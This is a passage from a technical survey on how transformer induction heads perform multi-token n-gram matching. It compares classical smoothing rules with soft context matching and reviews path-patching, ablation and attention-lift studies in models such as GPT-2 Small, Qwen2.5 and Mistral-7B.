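To choose heads for a larger test, Saanum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each head's output to predict whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the one before. Logistic regression can do much less computation than the two-layer probes above. Removing all the heads with a decoding accuracy above 85% sharply reduced both the models' accuracy and the induction heads' ability to find the right chunk. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. This control is essential because removing enough heads of any kind will hurt a model.

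The method of removing a head also matters. Setting its output to zero, as Saanum and colleagues did, can give later layers an input unlike any in training, so the model may perform worse for reasons that have little to do with the missing information. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* also tries replacing attention scores with their mean, which disturbs the model less.

A narrower intervention changes only the information about the token two back. It uses the first prompt, `e a b p f c b q g a b`, and a copy whose second token is `c` instead of `a`. You run the model on both and record the layer 3 head's output at `p` in the copy. You then rerun the original prompt, replacing only that head's output at `p` with the recorded one, so `p` now carries the information that `c b` came before it. If the layer 5 head uses the layer 3 head to match the older token, its attention to `p`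 should drop to about the level of its attention to `q`. If its attention doesn't change, the information reaches it by another route. Path patching extends this method to particular connections between heads.

Each of these tests should also measure the model's predictions, because a head can attend to the right token and still lower that token's probability. Şahin and colleagues trained a language model without any loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. Six of the ten heads with the highest matching scores in that model suppressed the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

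A low score can mislead as well. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) removed the second-layer heads of a small transformer one at a time. Only one removal did serious damage, and that head had a low induction score. The high-scoring heads seemed to make little difference, but heads that do the same job can compensate for each other when only one is missing. A test of whether a high-scoring head is used should therefore remove all the heads with similar scores together.

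## Work out which prediction rule the heads implement

There are many ways to turn the tokens that an n-gram head finds into probabilities. The simplest, exact counting, predicts poorly when there are few matches. In the running example, `a b c a b d c b a a b c a b`, it gives `a` and `b` zero probability after only three matches. If the prompt came from a random chain with independent rows and $\alpha = 1$, the probability that the next token is `a` or `b` would be 2/7.

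### Smoothing in classical n-gram models

N-gram language models had this problem long before transformers existed. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* lists additive, Jelinek-Mercer and Katz smoothing as the most widely used solutions.

Additive smoothing, or add-α, adds a constant $\alpha$ to the count of every possible continuation. This is optimal for chains with independent rows, but on other data it ignores useful evidence. In the example, it treats `a` and `b` alike, even though `a` has followed `b` before (after `c b`) and `b` never has.

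Jelinek-Mercer interpolation uses that evidence by mixing the estimates of every order from 0 to $k$:

$$p_{\text{JM}}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i\, \hat p_i(s), \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the exact count for the last $i$ tokens, and $\hat p_0$ is each token's overall frequency. The model's builder fixes the weights in advance, often by tuning them on held-out text. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for orders 2, 1 and 0, the example gives 0.588 for `c`, 0.290 for `d`, 0.086 for `a` and 0.036 for `b`.

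Katz back-off uses a shorter context only for continuations that have never followed the longer one. It lowers the counts of the continuations that have occurred and divides the freed probability among the others in proportion to the shorter context's estimates. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* gives the factor that makes the result sum to one, which is the freed probability divided by the total probability that the shorter context gives to the unseen continuations.

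Suppose the discount frees 20% of the probability at each order. After `b` alone, `c` gets 0.4, `d` and `a` get 0.2 each, and the freed 0.2 goes to `b`. After `a b`, `c` gets 0.533 and `d` gets 0.267. Since `a` and `b` are equally likely after `b` alone, they split the freed 0.2 evenly and get 0.1 each.

No classical smoothing method is best in every setting. Chen and Goodman (1996), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, tested how the ranking of methods changes with the amount of training data, the type of text and the n-gram order. According to *Similarity-Based Approaches*, their comparison showed that back-off and Jelinek-Mercer both perform consistently well, with back-off generally better for bigrams.

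### What a RegBench transformer's predictions resemble

Akyürek and colleagues compared the outputs of a 12-layer transformer with those of several known rules, over the first 100 symbols of each RegBench test problem. The model had trained on 2,500 problems. Its average total variation distance from each rule was:

| Compared with | TVD |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
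| 3-gram model with back-off (order 2) | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| The true language | 0.36 |

The learned reweighting model computes three distributions from the prompt: the overall symbol frequencies, what followed earlier occurrences of the last symbol, and what followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. A small feed-forward network with one hidden layer turns these into a prediction. It trains on the same problems as the transformer and learns how much weight to give each distribution. Akyürek and colleagues also tried a version that receives raw counts, but the version with normalised frequencies matched the transformer most closely.

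A two-layer transformer was closer to the 2-gram model (0.20) than to the 3-gram model (0.25), so it seems to rely mostly on one-symbol matches.

The large distance from the true language is partly unavoidable, since near the start of a problem no predictor can identify which automaton produced it. The distance from Baum–Welch is more informative, although a model could infer states by another method. The learned reweighting model, unlike the other rules, was trained on many automata, as the transformer was, so some of its closeness to the transformer may come from this shared training. The result shows that a function of order-0, order-1 and order-2 frequencies can get within 0.16 of the transformer's predictions, but it doesn't show how the transformer combines those frequencies.

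### Soft context matching

D'Angelo and colleagues derive a smoothing rule from the attention formula itself. In the circuit with one copying head per preceding token, each token that agrees adds $\beta$ to a position's score, so softmax multiplies that position's weight by $e^\beta$. If $m_j$ of the $k$ tokens agree, the prediction is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} e^{\beta m_j}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j = s]}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} e^{\beta m_j}}$$

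With $e^\beta = 10$, the positions in the running example get these weights:

| Tokens that agree | Positions | Tokens there | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 6, 12 | `c`, `d`, `c` | 100 |
| Only the newest | 9 | `a` | 10 |
| Only the older | 11 | `b` | 10 |
| Neither | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 14 | `a`, `b`, `c`, `b`, `a`, `a`, `b` | 1 |

The weights add up to 327. Token `c` gets 100 + 100 + 1 = 201 of this, `d` gets 100, and `a` and `b` get 13 each. The resulting probabilities are close to exact counting but contain no zeros:

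| Rule | `c` | `d` | `a` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft matching, $e^\beta = 10$ | 0.615 | 0.306 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Jelinek-Mercer, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.290 | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| Katz, 20% freed | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Add-one | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The rule also mixes estimates of different orders. If we write $e^\beta$ as $1 + \gamma$, so $\gamma = 9$ here, an exact match has weight $(1+9)^2 = 1 + 9 + 9 + 81$. The 1 is the position's contribution to the order-0 estimate, each 9 is its contribution to an estimate that matches one of the two tokens, and the 81 is its contribution to the order-2 estimate. A position where only one token matches has weight $1 + 9$, and a position where neither matches has weight 1.

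Adding these up over the prompt gives 12 for order 0, 72 for order 1 and 243 for order 2, or shares of 4%, 22% and 74%. (Exact matches get 92% of the attention, more than 74%, because they count towards the lower orders as well.)

### Where it departs from the classical rules

Jelinek-Mercer weights are the same for every prompt, whereas the shares in soft matching depend on the matches in the prompt. If the prompt has no exact match, the order-2 share is zero and the prediction comes from the shorter matches, without a separate backoff rule.

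However, the shares depend on the proportions of exact and partial matches, not their absolute numbers, so a prompt ten times as long with the same proportions would have the same shares. If all contexts over $S$ symbols are equally common, the order-$k$ share is about $(\gamma/(\gamma+S))^k$. With five symbols, $k = 2$ and $e^\beta = 10$, that is 41% at any length. So a head with a fixed $\beta$ keeps mixing in the lower orders even when it has thousands of exact matches, and its predictions stay biased on data from an order-2 chain. Under add-α smoothing, by contrast, the effect of α shrinks as matches accumulate.

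The second difference is that soft matching accepts matches with gaps, such as a match on the older token alone, which classical methods never use. To see the effect, add another `b` to the running example. The prompt now ends in `b b`, which has not occurred before, and the rules disagree about the most likely next token:

| Rule | `a` | `b` | `c` | `d` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
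| Back-off to the last token | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Soft matching, factor 10 for either token | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Soft matching, factor 10 for the newest and 2 for the older | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Equal weights favour `a` because it appeared two places after a `b` three times. Back-off does not count these matches and favours `c`. Prompts like this one are useful for testing a trained model, since the rules make nearly the same predictions on contexts with many exact matches. You can fit a separate $\beta$ for each offset to the model's predictions on one set of prompts, then check the fit on new prompts that end in unseen contexts.

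The limit of large $\beta$ only loosely resembles Katz's hard selection rule, although D'Angelo and colleagues describe it as that rule. With equal weights, the limit for `b b` gives `a` probability 4/9 and `c` probability 3/9, because a match on the older token counts as much as a match on the newest. The limit also gives no probability to unseen continuations when the prompt contains an exact match, while Katz's rule reserves some for them.

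### Pseudo-counts from a start token

In many models, every prompt begins with a beginning-of-sequence (start) token. D'Angelo and colleagues show how an n-gram head can use it for add-α smoothing. The start token's vector has $1/S$ in every coordinate, so attending to it adds the same amount to every symbol's probability. Its dot product with any one-hot token vector is also $1/S$, so its score, $\kappa$, is the same for every context.

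With the start token, the prediction becomes

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{e^\kappa / S + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j = s]}{e^\kappa + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}}$$

An exact match has weight $e^{k\beta}$. To add $\alpha$ to each of the $S$ counts, the start token needs the weight of $\alpha S$ exact matches:

$$e^\kappa = \alpha S\, e^{k\beta}$$

As $\beta$ grows, partial matches drop out and the prediction approaches $(c_s + \alpha)/(N + \alpha S)$, where $N$ is the number of exact matches and $c_s$ the number followed by $s$. In the running example with $\alpha = 1$, the start token counts as four exact matches. It gets 4/7 of the attention, and the three real matches get 1/7 each, which gives the add-one probabilities. (Mamba can also compute an add-constant estimate, without attention.)

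If $\beta$ is small, the head smooths twice, because partial matches add to the pseudo-counts. With $e^\beta = 10$ and $e^\kappa = 400$, `c` drops to 0.414 and `a` and `b` each rise to 0.155.

The start token's share of the attention is $\alpha S/(N + \alpha S)$, which falls from 57% with three matches to 12% with thirty. Later layers can therefore recover the number of matches from this share, as Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure*. A probe for raw counts might do better if it used this share.

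### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both mechanisms on order-2 chains over five symbols, with two ways of drawing the transition table. In the independent version, each row was a separate Dirichlet draw with $\alpha = 1$. In the hierarchical version, they drew a base distribution, then a distribution for each single token centred on the base, and then a row for each pair centred on the distribution for its newest token. The rows for `a b` and `c b` therefore tend to be similar. The parameter controlling this similarity was 5 at both levels, so knowing the distribution for `b` would carry about as much weight in a prediction as five observations of `a b`.

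The experiments compared three kinds of two-layer model: a disentangled transformer with hand-set weights, in which at most the $\beta$s were trainable; the same architecture with all its weights trained; and a standard transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, an MLP and normalisation. Training ran for a million steps, with the loss computed only on the last prediction. Each model was judged by the KL divergence of its predictions from the chain's true probabilities.

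On independent rows without a start token, the hand-set model with $\beta = 100$ did as badly as exact counting on short sequences. With a $\beta$ suited to the sequence length, it came close to the best possible predictor. The trained models also came close, and they spread their attention over exact and partial matches. With a start token, the hand-set model was nearly optimal even at $\beta = 100$, and the trained models attended mainly to exact matches and the start token.

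This change is sensible because, on independent rows, partial matches only keep probabilities away from zero, and a start token also does this without the noise.

On hierarchical rows, partial matches are informative, and the trained models still used them when a start token was present. All three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat add-α smoothing at every fixed $\alpha$ tried. The hand-set model needed only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ for the newest token and $\beta_2$ for the older one. This is good evidence that soft matching is enough to explain the trained models' performance on this task.

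The hierarchy is also a likely reason the trained models' $\beta_1$ was larger than their $\beta_2$. Two contexts with the same newest token share a parent distribution, while contexts that share only the older token generally don't.

These results have some limits. The experiments fixed the start token's vector at the neutral value from the construction, so the model did not have to learn it. In at least some runs without a start token, the first layer began with working copying heads, so those runs can't show that training would produce them. The hierarchical comparison used add-α baselines, which don't use shorter contexts. A tuned Jelinek-Mercer model would have been a harder test.

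### No proof of the best weights

Nobody has proved which $\beta$s minimise the expected loss for either kind of chain. D'Angelo and colleagues present the argument about parent distributions as an interpretation of $\beta_1 > \beta_2$ and don't claim that it is optimal. They prove that, under suitable symmetry conditions, the comparisons between tokens only test whether two tokens are equal throughout training. This supports the form of the rule but doesn't determine the $\beta$s.

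For independent rows without a start token, they give an approximation. It chooses $\beta$ so that partial matches add about $\alpha$ to each count on average:

$$e^\beta \approx 1 + \frac{S}{\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{n-k-1}\right)^{1/k} - 1}$$

The derivation assumes that all contexts are equally common, that contexts at different positions are independent, and that the added amounts stay close to their averages. None of these holds exactly in a short prompt.

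For the running example, the formula gives $e^\beta \approx 3.5$, so the factor of 10 above smooths too little. At 3.5, the prediction is 0.50 for `c`, 0.24 for `d` and 0.13 each for `a` and `b`, which is closer to the add-one values. For the five-symbol experiments, the formula gives about 4.8 at 32 tokens, 7.7 at 64 and 85 at 1,024. A model trained only on the last prediction in sequences of one length can use a single value, but a language model predicts at every position, so it would have to sharpen its attention as the prompt grows or smooth its predictions another way.

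### When the prompt must reveal the order

So far, every chain has had the same order. Soft matching can't infer an unknown order because its weights depend only on which tokens agree, not on how well each order has predicted the prompt.

A Bayesian predictor does use that record. Suppose order-1 and order-2 chains with $\alpha = 1$ are equally likely beforehand. Averaged over all possible transition tables, the last twelve tokens of the running example have a probability of one in 6.1 million under order 2 and one in 14.1 million under order 1. Order 2 is therefore 2.3 times as likely, so the best prediction gives the order-2 add-one estimate about 70% of the weight and the order-1 add-one estimate about 30%.

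Trained transformers do something similar. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a transformer trained on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains. On new chains, its predictions matched order-1 statistics when the chain had order 1 and order-3 statistics when it had order 3. The model used the simpler rule on order-1 chains even though an order-3 rule would eventually have converged to the right answer too. A mixture of orders 1 and 2 gave a similar result.

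The relevant order can also change from one token to the next. In a variable-order chain, the next token might depend only on the last token if that was `b` or `c`, but on the last two if it was `a`. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, trained transformers on random chains of this kind with three symbols, a maximum order of 5 and sequences of 1,536 tokens. For these chains the best possible predictor is a known algorithm from data compression, context-tree weighting. Zhou and colleagues show that its prediction has the form

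$$\hat p(s) = \sum_{l=0}^{D} \omega_l\, \frac{c_{l,s} + \alpha}{N_l + \alpha S}$$

where $D$ is the maximum order, $N_l$ is the number of earlier matches of the last $l$ tokens, and $c_{l,s}$ is how many of them $s$ followed. The formula combines add-α smoothing at each order with interpolation between orders. The weight $\omega_l$ is the probability, given the prompt, that exactly the last $l$ tokens matter. Calculating it also requires counts for other contexts. To judge whether the token before `b` matters, for instance, you have to compare what followed `a b` with what followed `c b`.

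Transformers with two or more layers came close to this optimum throughout the sequence, and adding layers helped slightly up to about four. One-layer models did little better than counting single tokens. Several heads attended to matches of different lengths, including matches of three tokens. Attention-only models did considerably worse than models that also had feed-forward layers, which suggests that the feed-forward layers help choose the weights.

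A model needs raw counts to choose the weights, but averaging over matches loses them. Zhou and colleagues show that a model can also recover the counts from a second set of averages, taken over the tokens that *preceded* each match. In the running example, `b` makes up 4 of the 13 tokens before the last, and `a` came before 3 of those 4. Multiplying 13 by 4/13 and 3/4 gives 3, the number of earlier occurrences of `a b`.

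To test whether counts matter, they fixed the first two layers to supply chosen statistics and trained only the feed-forward layer and the output. Performance fell slightly as they removed information about counts. An ordinary two-layer transformer performed more like the versions with full information. On RegBench, Akyürek and colleagues found that normalised frequencies gave the closest match to one transformer, but they didn't test whether counts improve predictions.

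A transformer may closely match the best rule only at the sequence lengths used in training. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports that large transformers matched context-tree weighting on two-symbol chains with a maximum order of 24, but did not generalise to longer sequences.

### The rule depends on the training data

Feder and Urbanke divide the computation into three parts. Attention does the first two, selecting the relevant positions and accumulating the information at them. The feed-forward layers do the third, using a learned estimator to turn the result into probabilities. The best estimator depends on the training distribution, so two models with identical heads could make different predictions from the same counts.

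Their simplest experiment involves no matching. One two-layer model was trained on sequences of coin flips in which the probability of heads was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on sequences where it could be anything from 0 to 1. On new coins with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the corresponding Bayesian predictors.

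A second experiment tested what models predict in a context they have never seen. Feder and Urbanke used order-1 chains over 64 symbols whose transition table rows all shared an underlying preference for some symbols. When the current symbol had just appeared for the first time, after 64 tokens, an eight-layer transformer beat a uniform guess by 0.793 bits, out of a possible 0.799. A model trained on chains without a shared preference gained almost nothing, which was also optimal.

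Backing off to overall symbol frequencies explains only part of this. On chains whose rows differed strongly from the shared preference, a rule based on frequencies was 0.211 bits worse than the best predictor, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse. The transformer must have combined information from many rows in a more elaborate way than this rule, which a single n-gram head with fixed weights could not do.

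Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the Bayesian predictor's loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. They propose comparing its attention patterns and internal activations with the counts that the Bayesian rule needs, separately for each kind of source.

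## Test for multi-token matching in models trained on text

Researchers who generate a random Markov chain know how many preceding tokens matter, but nobody knows this for ordinary text. The heads of a text-trained model also often perform several functions at once. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues wrote that the induction heads identified in real models match a single token, although a 2023 test on a small text-trained model gave evidence of multi-token matching.

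### Replace the input along chosen paths

The test came from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Path patching checks a claim about which connections in a network matter. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to the residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Path patching gives every appearance its own copy:

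$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, you can keep the original text in $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ and put an unrelated text into $x_3$. If the second layer doesn't use that output, the final output stays the same. In a transformer you can also split the paths by token position and by head, so you can replace only the information that travels from the token two back, through one first-layer head, into the keys of an induction head.

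Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a claim by how closely the patched model's loss follows the original loss, token by token:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{claim}} - L|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{none}} - L|}$$

Here $L$ is the original loss on the actual next token, $L_{\text{claim}}$ is the loss when only the claimed paths carry the original text, and $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss when none of the paths under study carry it. A perfect claim scores 100%, a claim that does no better than "none of these paths matter" scores 0%, and a worse one scores below zero.

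Because of the absolute values, a patched model's errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. One test article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk", so a patched model with weaker induction does better on "Jazz", but this improvement lowers its score. The 65% that Adam Scherlis reported for one-token matches measured recovered performance, so it is not comparable with the percentages below.

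### The long-induction result

The model was a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its position encodings entered the queries and keys but not the values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used attention maps to identify one previous-token head in the first layer (0.0) and two induction heads in the second (1.5 and 1.6). They tested the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out documents. Replacing the text on every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, and this change is the zero point of the scale.

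Suppose the head at position $i$ attends to position $j$, just after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Under the minimal induction hypothesis, the head's query depends only on the token at $i$, its value only on the token at $j$, and its key only on head 0.0's output at $j$. Together, these three claims explained 28.2% of the effect.

Part of the problem was that several first-layer heads attend to their own position, so the induction heads can read a token through those heads as well as directly. The "positional" refinement accounts for this by letting the query use the token at $i$, the key use the token at $j-1$, and the value use the token at $j$, each through any first-layer head.

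| Input to the induction heads | Minimal story | Positional refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

(The paper also gives the minimal key score as 53.3%.) Values and queries improved by more than 20 points, but keys barely improved. The refinement let the keys use seven more heads, which should help, but it also removed information from before $j-1$, which head 0.0 had been free to pass on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the earlier tokens were useful. Head 0.6 could carry information about them, since its attention maps show it attending to several recent tokens, like the fixed-window heads of the packed circuits.

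The "long induction" hypothesis adds those tokens back. With a window of $K$, the key at $j$ may depend on tokens $j-K$ to $j-1$, and the query at $i$ on tokens $i-K+1$ to $i$. A head of order $K$ has to compare these two windows. With $K=3$, the score for queries and keys together rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the score for all three inputs from 48.6% to 55.2%.

That is decent evidence that the heads use more than one token of context, but weaker evidence that they match three. Path patching shows where a head's information comes from, but not what the head does with it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that three was the shortest window that performed well, but they don't give scores for other lengths. They also didn't try adding an equal number of paths from unrelated tokens, which would have shown how much any extra paths raise the score.

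Head 1.5 also attends to tokens that tend to recur, such as proper nouns, regardless of what came before them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this "parroting". Letting the head's keys depend on the token at $j$ itself raised the total by 18.3 points to 73.5%, compared with a gain of 6.6 points from the longer window.

They also scored the long hypothesis on two subsets of tokens, apparently for head 1.5 alone, since the baseline differs. The first subset, taken from *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an earlier study of a similar model, contains tokens where induction is useful. The second contains uncommon tokens that had merely appeared before. Calculated from the printed losses, the percentage explained is about 76% on the first subset and 46% on the second. Longer matching thus describes the head fairly well when it is doing induction, but the head does induction only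 some of the time.

### Two heads of different order in GPT-2 Small

The path-patching test treated the two induction heads as a pair, so it can't show whether both used the longer window. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small and found that they differ. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features most tied to head 5.1 responded to repeats of two or more tokens. This suggested a hypothesis that the researchers then tested without the autoencoder.

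The test used random tokens with a repeated prefix of varying length. When only one token matched, head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that should come next, while head 5.5 gave that token about 0.7. When at least two tokens matched, head 5.1 gave it over 0.7.

Next, they took passages from the training distribution in which at least two tokens matched and replaced the older one with a random token, leaving a one-token match. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads read the same residual stream, so the random token can't simply have disrupted everything at that layer.

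The heads also differ in how much they directly contribute to predicting the correct token. Head 5.1's contribution rises steeply once two tokens match, while head 5.5's stays roughly constant. This test is probably the cleanest demonstration of an n-gram head in a pretrained language model, because few others change one token at a time on real text.

The test shows that head 5.1 has an order of at least 2. Replacing the older of two tokens also breaks any match of three or four tokens, so the test can't show whether the head also matches tokens further back.

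The usual score for larger models comes from a test on repeated random sequences, which doesn't show how many preceding tokens a head matches. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98. But heads like 5.1 and 5.5 would both pass this test, so it doesn't distinguish them. Attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence each other, don't show the number of tokens matched either. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the original graphs hold attention patterns fixed and so omit why a head attends where it does.

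### Adaptive induction heads

Saanum and colleagues looked for heads that select among several successors of the same token. Besides removing one previous-token head, as described earlier, they ran a broader set of tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They repeated some of these tests on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

The main task used eight random tokens from the model's vocabulary, arranged in four different orders. Each of these four chunks appeared eight times, in shuffled order, for a prompt of 256 tokens. A harder version used chunks of four tokens and arranged four of these chunks in four different orders to form larger chunks, for a prompt of 512 tokens. The larger chunk determines which small chunk comes next.

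Saanum and colleagues selected induction heads with the standard repeated-sequence test, then measured how often each one attended to a successor from the right kind of chunk. Some heads, mostly in earlier layers, never learned to distinguish the successors. Others, in later layers, became more accurate as the prompt went on. All seven models had these later heads, which the paper calls "adaptive". Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance performance and greatly impaired the largest, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

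The main task doesn't require the heads to recognise an abstract context, although their name suggests that they do. In four random orders of eight tokens, about two thirds of adjacent pairs occur in only one order, as do about 95% of triples. An ordinary n-gram head of order 2 or 3 would therefore usually find the right successors, and it would improve along the prompt simply because it would have more matches to find. Head 14-8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B attends to a run of several preceding tokens and could supply the information such an n-gram head needs.

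In the harder version, the last four tokens at the end of a four-token chunk are the same whichever larger chunk they belong to, so a head that picks successors from the right larger chunk must use information from at least five tokens back. It could get this information from a long window built up over several layers or from a compact representation of the chunk. Saanum and colleagues could decode whether a larger chunk was of the same kind as the one before it, but only in later layers and less accurately than for small chunks. Both explanations fit this result. Replacing one token in a familiar chunk with a new one could distinguish them, because it would break an exact match for the next few positions but leave most of the evidence about the chunk intact.

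Exact matching can't fully explain head 19-3's attention on natural language. In one prompt, the writer visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, visits San Francisco, and then remembers the Alamo and how much they liked "San". The word before this last "San" differs from the words before the earlier two. Head 19-3, which did well on the synthetic task, still attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", whereas head 2-3 attended about equally to both. Sixteen such sentences, each in two orders, gave the same pattern. In another sentence, "the Bank of" precedes both candidates and the blank, so even a three-word match can't distinguish between the candidates.

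Completing many of these sentences requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that Stephen King writes fiction. Earlier layers may have computed the answer before the head attended to it, in which case the attention would result from the prediction instead of producing it. Saanum and colleagues report attention on these sentences but do not report removing any heads.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined heads in Llama2-7b that other researchers had identified as causally important for induction. These heads attended most strongly to a repeated item when the phrase around it had the same surface form in both places. This fits multi-token matching, but the comparison changes a whole phrase at once, so it doesn't show how many preceding tokens the heads match.

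### Match length in Mistral-7B

The most direct measurement in a larger model comes from Oskin, who tested all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin grouped earlier positions by how many tokens in a row match the end of the current text, then divided the attention each position gets by the head's average attention at a similar distance. This ratio, called lift, is 1 when the head has no preference.

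| Heads | One token matches | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 19, head 8 | 5.3 | 20.5 | 22.7 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

These figures measure attention to the token *after* a match, which is the token an induction head has to attend to. The lifts given earlier for this model measure attention to the last matched token.

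Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for one matched token, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high for longer matches. Most of this model's strong induction heads are therefore sensitive to more than one token. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, one of the two heads tested kept most of its attention on one-token matches.

Oskin interprets this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found in small models. The numbers support a preference for longer matches, but not a constant multiplier for each additional token. In the thirteen heads that Oskin lists individually, a second matching token multiplies the lift by between 2.1 and 8.5, while going from two tokens to three or more multiplies it by between 0.8 and 1.3. On this measure, most of these heads behave roughly like order-2 heads.

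The plateau could have several causes. The soft-matching rule allows a different weight for each offset, and the weight for the third token may be small. A head that already gives most of its attention to a two-token match has little more to give to a longer one. Long matches in a novel also differ from short ones because they include many stock sequences of common words, which almost anything can follow.

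Oskin also tested which earlier occurrence of the current token the heads pick. Oskin selected sixteen heads using half of the novels. On the other half, a rule predicted whatever followed the earlier occurrence that these heads attended to. Adding this rule to a fixed word-based predictor raised agreement with the model's own top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Rules that chose the occurrence from the text alone, including one that took the longest exact match, added at most 0.96 points.

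The heads and the longest-match rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In roughly a tenth of cases, the heads' choice was right and the longest match was wrong. In nearly 80% of those cases, the heads' choice matched only the current token. It often came from the same scene. After "to pay the", for example, the heads copied "coach" from an earlier "to tell the coach".

By construction, exact matching fails in these cases, so they will tend to show little overlap. Oskin did not measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates, and did not remove any heads. Still, the same heads seem to attend more to a longer match when there is one, and to select by content otherwise.

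### What can pass for a longer match

Repetition is the most common problem. In Şahin and colleagues' training data, 31.7% of tokens completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the context, so a one-token match could have supplied the right answer. Only positions where one-token and two-token matches predict different next tokens can show how many preceding tokens a head matches, as with the constructed prompts used to find the heads.

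If the second copy of a repeated sequence always starts a fixed distance after the first, a head can find the right token by position alone, without matching any tokens. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) avoids this by drawing a new length, between 24 and 48 tokens, and a new starting point for every repeated sequence.

Tokenisation splits words, so a head can match several tokens that all belong to one word. The tokeniser of the two-layer model above splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head that matches "D" and "urs" has matched two tokens but only part of a word, and "urs" alone would probably have been enough to predict "ley". A useful measurement would report matches within a word separately from matches that span several words.

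Heads may also match tokens that are similar but not identical. When Şahin and colleagues counted similar tokens as matches, using a fairly loose threshold, the share of predictable tokens rose from 31.7% to 52.5%. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their vectors are close. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "fuzzy" induction head that connects "gleam" with "dream" by sound, and mentions "aunt" matching "uncle". A test based on exact tokens would miss these matches or record them as too short.

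Writers who repeat a phrase often do so soon afterwards, so longer matches may also be nearer. Oskin's comparison with other positions at a similar distance removes much of the effect of recency. Leaving out everything within 64 tokens changed each lift by at most one point.

### How far the small models carry over

The parts of the circuit appear in text-trained models. Head 0.6 in the two-layer model and head 14-8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B spread their attention over recent tokens, and later heads attend more to positions where more than one token matches. Replacing a token in GPT-2 Small and removing a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B both changed the attention of later heads in the way expected of an n-gram circuit.

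The prediction rule is much less certain. D'Angelo and colleagues used five symbols, contexts of two tokens and data with no other information useful for prediction. A language model can also use stored knowledge, similar words and the topic of the passage, and Mistral-7B often selects an occurrence other than the longest match. None of the studies of text-trained models above tests whether the resulting probabilities follow add-α smoothing, Jelinek-Mercer interpolation or soft context matching.

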